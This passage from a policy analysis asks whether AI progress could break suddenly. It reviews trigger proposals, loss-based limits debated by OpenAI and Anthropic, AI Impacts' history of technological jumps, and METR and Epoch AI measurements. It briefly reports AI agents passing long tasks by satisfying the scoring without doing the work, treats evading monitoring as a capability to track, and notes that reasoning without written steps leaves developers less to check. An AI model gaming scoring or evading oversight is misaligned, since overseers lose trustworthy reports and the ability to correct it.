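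The tests also differ in how early they would give warning. The break would already have happened by the time change overwhelmed labour markets or harm outgrew oversight. The self-improvement test should give warning sooner, but the words "without human oversight" create a loophole, because a developer could let AI do nearly all of its research and still pass as long as an employee signed off the results. Progress could remain as forecastable as usual throughout a runaway acceleration, for the reasons DeepMind's researchers give.

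Negele and colleagues suggest possible triggers for faster decision-making in Europe: AI that works independently on month-long tasks, widespread disruption of the labour market, or a credible demonstration that someone could misuse AI to cause a catastrophe. Model testers could report the first, statistical offices the second and security services the third. Statistical offices would probably be the slowest, since they usually publish after the event.

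### Proposals by OpenAI and Anthropic

In late 2026, two leading developers discussed triggers that would apply to themselves. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing common limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Companies would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone.

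In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one that shares its makers' goals, if it far exceeded human understanding.

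In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The criticism has some merit as long as the companies that want to proceed also judge whether their own safeguards are good enough. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks. But OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, which Altman and Brockman described as a real competitive setback. Shared limits would impose a similar setback on its rivals.

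Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but identified three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss does not capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward successful outputs. Companies can change the figure by altering how they train or test a model. A limit on loss would also encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

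oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives figures for four OpenAI models, with Anthropic's index of their overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If the companies had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.90, the limit would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to o3, the more capable model. Such a limit can both miss an abrupt gain and raise a false alarm. The companies would also have trouble agreeing on a number, because each measures loss on its own private code. Outsiders can compare how fast the loss curves fall but not how low they are.

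Loss can also understate the changes it captures. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once loss fell to about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next fragment of text rose from 37 to 47 per cent. A planner could not infer from those two figures that one model struggled with school mathematics and the other could do original research, and an alarm set to respond to a sharp bend in the loss curve might never have gone off.

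Computing power, another smooth measure, has similar gaps. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that Anthropic developed most of the Claude models released in 2026 with training runs of fewer than 10²⁶ operations, often far fewer. California's 2025 frontier AI law uses that figure to decide which models it covers, so a trigger set at the same level could miss some of the most capable models. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentator from the evaluation group METR prefers perplexity to computing power because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

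Loss does sometimes give the right signal. The Chinese report also describes an unreleased Anthropic model from November whose loss fell sharply and whose capability score rose well above that of the company's best public model. But a government that tested only released models would not have known about it. Kaplan suggests combining several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also raises the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies. Combining measures would cover more kinds of break than any single curve, and measuring the speedup in AI research would supply the number missing from Makrehchi's self-improvement test.

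### How early a trigger has to fire

Even a good measure needs a threshold low enough to leave time for a response. Suppose a government believes that serious disruption will begin when AI can complete tasks that take a person a working month, or 160 hours. If the task time horizon doubles every four months and the government needs a year to act, the horizon will double three times during that year. The threshold must therefore be one-eighth of 160 hours, or 20 hours.

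| Doubling time | Trigger if the response takes 3 months | If it takes 12 months | If it takes 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 119 hours | 49 hours | 15 hours |
| 4 months | 95 hours | 20 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 3 months | 80 hours | 10 hours | 38 minutes |

The Government Office for Science's figures match the bottom row. They put the horizon at 12 hours in February 2026, already past the 10-hour trigger, so a government that needed a year to respond should already have started. Those figures describe software tasks that AI completes only half the time, so a trigger that required reliable work across many occupations would be reached later. A government that passed the necessary law in advance and needed only three months to put it into effect could wait until the horizon reached 80 hours.

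## How often have other technologies advanced in sudden jumps?

A government deciding whether to pay for a contingency plan needs some idea of how likely a break is, and the history of other technologies is a starting point. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, covers that history in the most detail. The group collected cases until 2020, from pyramids to particle accelerators, to find out how common sudden jumps are and whether to expect one in AI.

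### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers measured each jump by how many years early it came. In their example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that rise would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

*jump in years = progress since the last record ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the last record*

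For exponential trends, the calculation uses doublings. If a measure used to double every ten years and then rises eightfold in five years, it has doubled three times. That is 30 years of progress at the old rate, so the jump is 25 years.

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the team recorded every jump of more than ten years' worth of progress and called those of at least a hundred years large. It called a jump robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend, because a point far from a sparse or noisy trend is not very surprising. The team assumed that growth was linear or exponential unless the data very clearly showed otherwise. It also updated the trend as it went, so after two fast steps in a row it usually treated the faster pace as normal.

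Measuring jumps in years of progress allows comparisons between bombs and bridges, but a jump in a fast-moving field can hardly qualify. AI Impacts would not have recorded the thousandfold jump in the earlier example, because it skipped less than six years of progress. A measure that doubles every seven months would have to rise about 145,000-fold at once to pass the ten-year mark.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

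The team studied 38 trends in 21 areas and found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, 39 of them large. Most departed from trends too unclear to make the jumps remarkable. Only ten events clearly produced more than a century of progress at once.

| Event | Measure | Years of progress skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, late 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
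| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
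| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some of these jumps mattered very little. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years before its owners sold it to a company that laid telegraph cables. The Paris Gun, which Germany used in the First World War, was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Some famous inventions are not among them. Penicillin caused no jump in the figures for syphilis deaths in the United States. The clearest effect of the printing press was faster growth in book production, whose doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.

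*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a summary by one of the project's main researchers, reports that large robust jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all progress in the average trend. The rest came from smaller steps and less clear jumps. Grace expects many details to contain errors, but would be surprised if corrections to the list of ten events added or removed more than three.

### How the jumps happened

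Before 1945, explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equalled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 if the earlier trend is drawn differently. Physicists had discovered a new source of energy, and the American government then spent about $23 billion (in 2018 dollars) to exploit it.

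The telegraph needed no new physics to cross the Atlantic in 1858, because it already worked on land. Ships took more than a week to carry a message from New York to London. The first cable was much faster for short messages, although it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words and failed after about six weeks. For messages of more than about 1,400 words, a ship would have been quicker. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* points out that a measure as narrow as message speed across the Atlantic makes jumps more likely, because it leaves out technologies that work only over short distances or on land.

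Aircraft entered the record for transatlantic speed in a similar way. Grace notes that the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that ocean liners averaged by 1909. Had it been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. But planes had to fly about 1,600 miles before their speed counted, and by the time one did so in 1919, planes were about four times as fast as the best liner. An unpowered missile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first to do so was bound to break the record by a wide margin. Anyone tracking the speed of rockets separately could have predicted that jump.

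Land speed records instead began improving much faster. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds that the record rose by 1.8 miles per hour each year just before jet-powered cars took over in 1964, and by 164 just after. No record was more than ten years early when measured against a single straight line through the whole history, but four were 12 to 25 years early when measured against several shorter lines.

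Neither of the two AI trends contained a jump of more than ten years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and finds no jump larger than four years, which occurred in 2008. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, turned the field towards deep learning even though it was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. However, the researchers had only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

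Changes of slope may be the more useful warning. Grace counted fairly sharp changes in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one change coincided with a jump. Record temperatures for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The count was quick and nobody had checked it, but if it holds up, a planner who sees a jump should expect faster progress to follow.

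### Why the rate is a loose upper bound

AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, partly by offering a reward and by searching Google for images of abrupt graphs, and then chose the cases that looked promising and had usable data. Twelve of the 38 trends it studied, or 32 per cent, had at least one large robust jump. A random selection of trends would presumably have had fewer jumps, so AI Impacts treats its rate as a loose upper bound.

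Sempere (2020), in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. Nineteen seemed to have had a jump, 12 of them a big one. Sempere guessed that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' tests, which gives 4 in 50, and rounded this to about 10 per cent. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had investigated seven of the technologies Sempere thought likely to have had a big jump and confirmed three. That share is close to the third Sempere guessed, but seven is a small sample. Sempere also relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and personal judgement, and suspected that an interest in jumps had led to some false positives.

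A jump can also disappear when someone fits a different curve. With the usual linear or exponential trends, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made 11 jumps of more than ten years between 1637 and 1876. But the data fit better with a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates until it reaches infinity on a particular date, here in the late 1860s. Against that curve there were no jumps, and the *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years early instead of about 400.

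The hyperbola fit the earlier growth in ship size well, but it would have forecast the 1870s very badly. By many measures, nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. A forecaster in 1850 who used an exponential curve would therefore have been surprised repeatedly, while one who used a hyperbola would have been right until it predicted ships of infinite size.

### Which measures matter?

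Nuclear weapons gave far more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but not obviously more per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. An additional early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, and the average for all bombs made by 1946, including upfront costs, was about $111,000 per ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online analysis, compares cost per death instead. It estimates that nuclear bombing was competitive with firebombing by the end of the war, even counting the Manhattan Project, and ten times cheaper by 1950.

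In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, Grace (2015) guessed that progress is generally smoother on measures that people really care about, because they search hard for improvements and there are many small ones to find. The later data fit this fairly well. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. But Grace also noted that nuclear weapons might be an exception. One plane could carry a nuclear bomb, while delivering the same explosive power with ordinary bombs took many planes and crews, so the full cost of an attack may have dropped more suddenly than the cost of the explosive.

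Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a sudden take-off, objects that progress often looks smooth only in hindsight, once analysts know what to plot. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while observers can measure it only vaguely. Its IQ would reach 73 after six years and 219 after seven. Although the growth rate never changes, observers would see years of useless systems and then one that outclassed humans. A reader of Sempere's essay made a related point by asking whether progress in large ships had been continuous for the Aztecs.

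The researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky's opponent, replies that a valuable goal attracts many people, and that progress in crowded fields is mostly gradual by most measures. On this view, the Wright brothers could surprise everyone because few others were trying and their first plane had little practical use. DeepMind's researchers make much the same argument for continuity in AI. The argument is most convincing for things AI companies already compete on, such as test scores and price. It is less convincing for abilities that nobody is trying to improve or measure, which could include some that worry governments, such as evading human oversight.

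Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, suggests that the two sides can disagree about the same graph because describing how a measure moved is different from asking whether a forecaster at the time would have been surprised. On the graph, the second transatlantic cable is a jump of 1,335 years. But it performed about as well as a good telegraph cable of its day, so a sensible forecaster in 1865 would have asked when someone would pay for another attempt. Secrecy can make an advance harder to predict than it looks in hindsight. Probably nobody in early 1945 knew the state of both the American and the German nuclear programmes, so even a well-informed forecaster lacked data that historians now have.

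### What a base rate tells a planner about AI

Planners can start from a base rate, the frequency of an event in comparable past cases, before they consider what is special about AI. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the rate for all technologies "extremely low" and finds none of the arguments for treating AI as an exception convincing, though it considers the question open. One argument is that developers could copy the first AGI onto huge numbers of computers. The group answers that this is true of all software, and that a new program usually replaces one that is slightly worse and just as widespread, so copying would enlarge an existing jump but not cause one. AI Impacts based its assessment on about five confirmed cases. By 2020 Grace had concluded that large jumps were more common than expected, though still not very common.

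In the 38 trends, large robust jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1 per cent a year, or 1 per cent a decade. Sempere adjusted the figures for AI by judgement, and admits that the adjustment was not principled. The adjusted figures are a 30 per cent chance that AI is the kind of technology that makes such a jump and, if so, a 2 per cent chance of one each year. Together these come to about 5.5 per cent over ten years. The contingency plan in the earlier example breaks even at 4 per cent, so it would be worth buying on Sempere's figure but not on the raw rate.

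Neither figure is the chance of the break that the plan is meant for. For a measure that doubles every seven months, a large jump of a century's progress would mean multiplying it by a number with 52 digits, so AI could overturn an economy with a far smaller jump. The count also excludes a measure's first rise above zero, and some abilities of AGI might have no earlier record. AI Impacts responds that any important ability would also show up in some broader, older measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

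The cases are more helpful in showing where to look. Planes and missiles were improving quickly for years before they qualified for the transatlantic record, and a planner can watch for AI systems in the same position, such as those that work fast and cheaply but still make too many mistakes to be used unsupervised. People did the research behind every jump in these lists, and Sempere notes that the base rate estimates might apply only as long as that remains true.

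## Do measurements of AI progress show a steady trend or a break?

Measurements of AI itself can show whether its progress has sped up, which base rates from other technologies cannot. The best-known measurements show a change of slope around 2024, when progress became markedly faster. None of them shows a sudden jump equal to more than a few years of progress. Yet in 2026 AI began to solve famous mathematical problems many times faster than people ever had.

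### How smoothly does prediction error fall?

*Loss*, the prediction error that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed as a basis for limits, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the fragment of text that actually followed, averaged over many texts. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published the best-known scaling law, which predicts loss from the resources that go into training, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). If developers increase model size and data along with computing power, they found, then:

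*loss is proportional to 1 ÷ (computing power)^0.05*

By this formula, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts loss by about 11 per cent, for small and large models alike. Hobbs and colleagues report that computing power grows roughly fourfold a year, which implies that loss falls by about 7 per cent a year. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind added a minimum loss to the formula, because some of what people write is unpredictable and no model can remove that part of the error.

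Loss can fall smoothly while an ability improves suddenly, because loss averages over every fragment of text and most fragments have nothing to do with any one ability. Suppose that one fragment in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and that a model goes from guessing among 100 possible answers to learning arithmetic, raising the probability it gives the right answer from 1 per cent to 90 per cent. Loss on that fragment drops by 4.5, but average loss drops by only 0.0045, or about 0.2 per cent if it stood at 2, which is too small a change to notice on the loss curve.

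### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues listed dozens of abilities that appeared only in larger models. For instance, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers argued that nobody could have predicted these gains by extrapolating from smaller models.

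Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for getting some digits right, its arithmetic improved smoothly with size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the apparent jumps occurred under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss. They also made image-recognition models seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

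DeepMind's researchers point out that users still care whether the whole answer is right. Much of what Wei and colleagues called emergence was therefore a threshold effect.

### What METR's time horizon measures

The evaluation group METR introduced the task time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gave the same tasks to AI agents. For each AI they then fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. In simplified form:

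*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^b)*

The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which an AI has a 50 per cent chance of success, and *b* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If *b* were 1, an AI with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at 80 per cent of three-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 48-hour tasks. It would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about seven minutes or less. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

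A 50% success rate can combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people as new to the task as a freelance contractor would be, so an employee who knows the project would usually be quicker. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task rather than how long the AI works on it, since AI agents typically finish several times faster than people.

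### Seven months, four months or three?

The OECD's team and the British Government Office for Science both relied on METR's data but suggest very different growth rates. METR has also revised its own estimate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, shortened the estimated doubling time of the time horizon since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Over the whole record, it found a doubling time of 196 days. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the most recent figure, a doubling every 3.6 months, from METR's November 2026 update.

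| Source of the estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues | Historical trend to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | Whole record | 6.5 months | 3.6-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 4.3 months | 7-fold |
| METR, November 2026 | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10-fold |
| Government Office for Science's two endpoints | March 2024 to February 2026 | 3.1 months | 15-fold |

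The OECD's seven-month doubling time is a reasonable average of the whole record, but it already substantially understated the current pace when the OECD team stopped collecting evidence in October 2025. Two months earlier, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

The British figure errs in the other direction. If the horizon had been 4 minutes in March 2024 and then doubled every 131 days, it would have reached about 2 hours and 40 minutes by February 2026, not 12 hours. Much of the difference may come from the endpoints. The 12-hour horizon is for Claude Opus 4.6, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The doubling time would be 3.6 months at 5.3 hours and 2.3 months at 66 hours.

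*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that every doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, extra length added almost no difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The British figure starts in that easier range, which covers nearly three of its seven and a half doublings, so a three-month doubling time probably overstates how fast AI was improving.

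Later results suggest that the length of the tasks AI models can finish doubles about every four months. According to Faisal, the longest tasks that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish take a person about a working week. An increase from 12 hours in February 2026 to 40 hours in September would be 1.7 doublings in seven months. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it agrees with METR's estimates.

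A fall in the doubling time from about seven months to about four makes the trend steeper, but is not a one-time jump in level. One of the larger recent steps was from Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of about five hours, to Opus 4.6 two and a half months later. Opus 4.6 came about three months earlier than a 4.3-month doubling time would predict.

The faster pace may not last. *METR time horizons*, a forum post on the January revision, attributes it to developers' rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning. They cannot keep increasing that spending as quickly once it takes up a sizeable share of their computing budgets, so the post forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The November figure does not yet show one.

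### Measuring very long tasks

METR warns that its January task set gives unreliable results above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated. When an AI succeeds at almost everything, the few tasks it still fails determine its horizon. Cotra adds that many of the human times for long tasks are guesses. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers also rejected at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the AI had satisfied the scoring without doing the work.

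These problems affect the height of the curve more than its slope. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied METR's treatment of the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The slope could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, as it may have done. Their quick times would make the long tasks look shorter than they are, and recent progress look slower.

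*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements in November to much longer tasks. For most of the new tasks, the time a human would need is an estimate, because few people can be hired to spend weeks on a test.

### Work without an answer key

A computer can check the answers to most of METR's tasks, but the November update added some that require judgement. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for METR to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But according to Faisal, METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model was "clearly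 below" it. METR has too few tasks that require judgement to calculate a doubling time for them.

Horizons also look much shorter inside companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the company figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart implied, so the gap widened.

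METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result, so a gap is to be expected. Impossible requests could widen it. If 15 per cent of what employees ask for cannot be done, an AI has to succeed at 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall. On the simplified curve above, with *b* equal to 1, this would shorten the measured horizon to a quarter of its true length. That fourfold reduction is large, but far too small to explain a factor of 33. The faster trend since 2024 is well established for work that a computer can check, but much less certain for other work.

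### Epoch AI's search for a breakpoint

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is broader than METR's time horizons, drawing on 37 benchmarks according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so models that took different tests can be compared on one scale.

To look for a break, Epoch AI fitted a line to the best score over time and allowed it to bend once. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places the bend in April 2024, with scores rising 90 per cent faster afterwards. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the change at from about 8 points a year to about 15. METR's time horizons showed a similar bend in October 2024, after which they grew 40 per cent faster. The earlier slope in Epoch AI's scores depends partly on those from before 2023, which are very uncertain.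 Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* also acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single bend allows.

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* reported a more thorough test. The team compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures: the index, METR's horizons, a combination of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. They fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date and checked how well it predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process.

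Three of the four measures had accelerated. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning models started slightly higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This may be because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for, but there was also too little early data to detect acceleration reliably.

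Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well as the two lines, and the data up to April 2026 could not rule out either. The difference matters for planning because the two lines imply a faster but steady trend, while the curves imply that progress keeps accelerating.

Scores since then are closer to a steady trend than to a break. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. The 12-point gain from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-6 Astra, over the ten months to September 2026, is about 14 points a year, almost exactly the pace since 2024. Uncertainty about Gemini's score alone widens this estimate to between 9 and 17 points a year.

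Anthropic's own version of the index shows a larger speed-up than the public one. METR examined it in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises METR's result as progress about twice as fast over the latest year as in the year before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the best public score had also risen twice as fast, it would have been close to 180 by September. The two indexes may use different tests, and Anthropic can measure models that it has not released. Outsiders cannot easily resolve the difference, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

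All these comparisons assume that each point on the scale represents the same amount of ability. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no such scale exists. The distance between two scores on Epoch AI's index depends on modelling assumptions, just as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. Stretching the upper part of the scale could turn a straight line into an upward curve. The 2024 bend is more believable because METR's horizons, which have a natural unit, bend at about the same time. However, both measures lean towards the kinds of task developers were training their models to do.

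### A possible level jump

The clearest candidate for a level jump is in a narrower skill, solving problems without writing out any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's 50 per cent horizon on this skill is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted a horizon of more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra therefore seems to be three or four years ahead of their forecast.

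The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, and it ranges from 8 minutes to an hour. Even 8 minutes would be more than a year ahead of the forecast. Such a jump is well short of AI Impacts' ten-year mark, but a few years could matter a good deal to a developer that supervises its models by reading their written reasoning, because a model that needs to write less gives the developer less reasoning to check.

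### From 5 to 98 per cent in fourteen months

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. Its top level, Tier 4, consists of research-level questions. The best AI scored about 5 per cent when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

A steady rise in ability can produce a leap like this. In Epoch AI's statistical model of mathematics tests, the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

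*chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))*

The table shows the scores that would connect the two real results if all the questions were equally difficult and ability grew by the same amount every month.

| Months after July 2025 | Ability gained, as a share of the total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% |
| 3.5 | 25% | 22% |
| 7 | 50% | 59% |
| 10.5 | 75% | 89% |
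| 14 | 100% | 97.6% |

The score climbs 67 points in the middle seven months, although ability grows at a steady rate throughout. With the same growth in ability, the score fourteen months before the launch would have been 0.007 per cent, which any tester would have recorded as zero.

Epoch AI's general index fits this account. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 and Astra scores 166, a gain of about 15 points a year. Astra scores 170 on mathematics alone, so progress in mathematics may have been somewhat faster than in other subjects. Still, a test on which scores go from one end of the range to the other in just over a year is a poor way to detect a break, because it registers very little progress before the climb and none after it.

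### Thirty-two open problems in six months

Outside the tests, mathematicians have also seen a sudden rise in the number of open problems resolved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a whole year was four.

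That means at most 31 solutions in 34 years, or fewer than one a year. At that rate, 32 solutions would have taken at least 35 years. By the method AI Impacts used for ships and telegraphs, this is a jump of more than 34 years, well above the ten-year mark. No general measure of AI ability shows a comparable jump in the same months.

Steady growth in ability could still be the cause. People had already solved the easier problems, so those left on such a list were all at least a little too hard for the mathematicians who had tried them. An AI that improves steadily solves none of them for years. Once it passes the level at which people had stopped, it can start solving problems that had accumulated over decades. Epoch AI's index rises by 15 points a year, or 7 to 8 points in six months, so about a third of the list would have to lie within that narrow range of difficulty. That is possible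 if many of the problems had been only slightly out of reach.

Repeated attempts make the threshold sharper. A computer can check a formal proof, so a developer can run an AI on the same problem many times and easily discard the failures. The table assumes 1,000 independent attempts.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
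| 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | Nearly 100% |

The chance of success per attempt grows tenfold at every step, yet the chance of ever solving the problem goes from almost zero to almost certain in three steps. Developers can also raise that chance by paying for more attempts. Part of the burst may therefore reflect a decision to spend heavily on famous problems, with no change in how fast the models were improving.

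Djbinder found no support for another explanation, that AI had suddenly become good at one trick, such as finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

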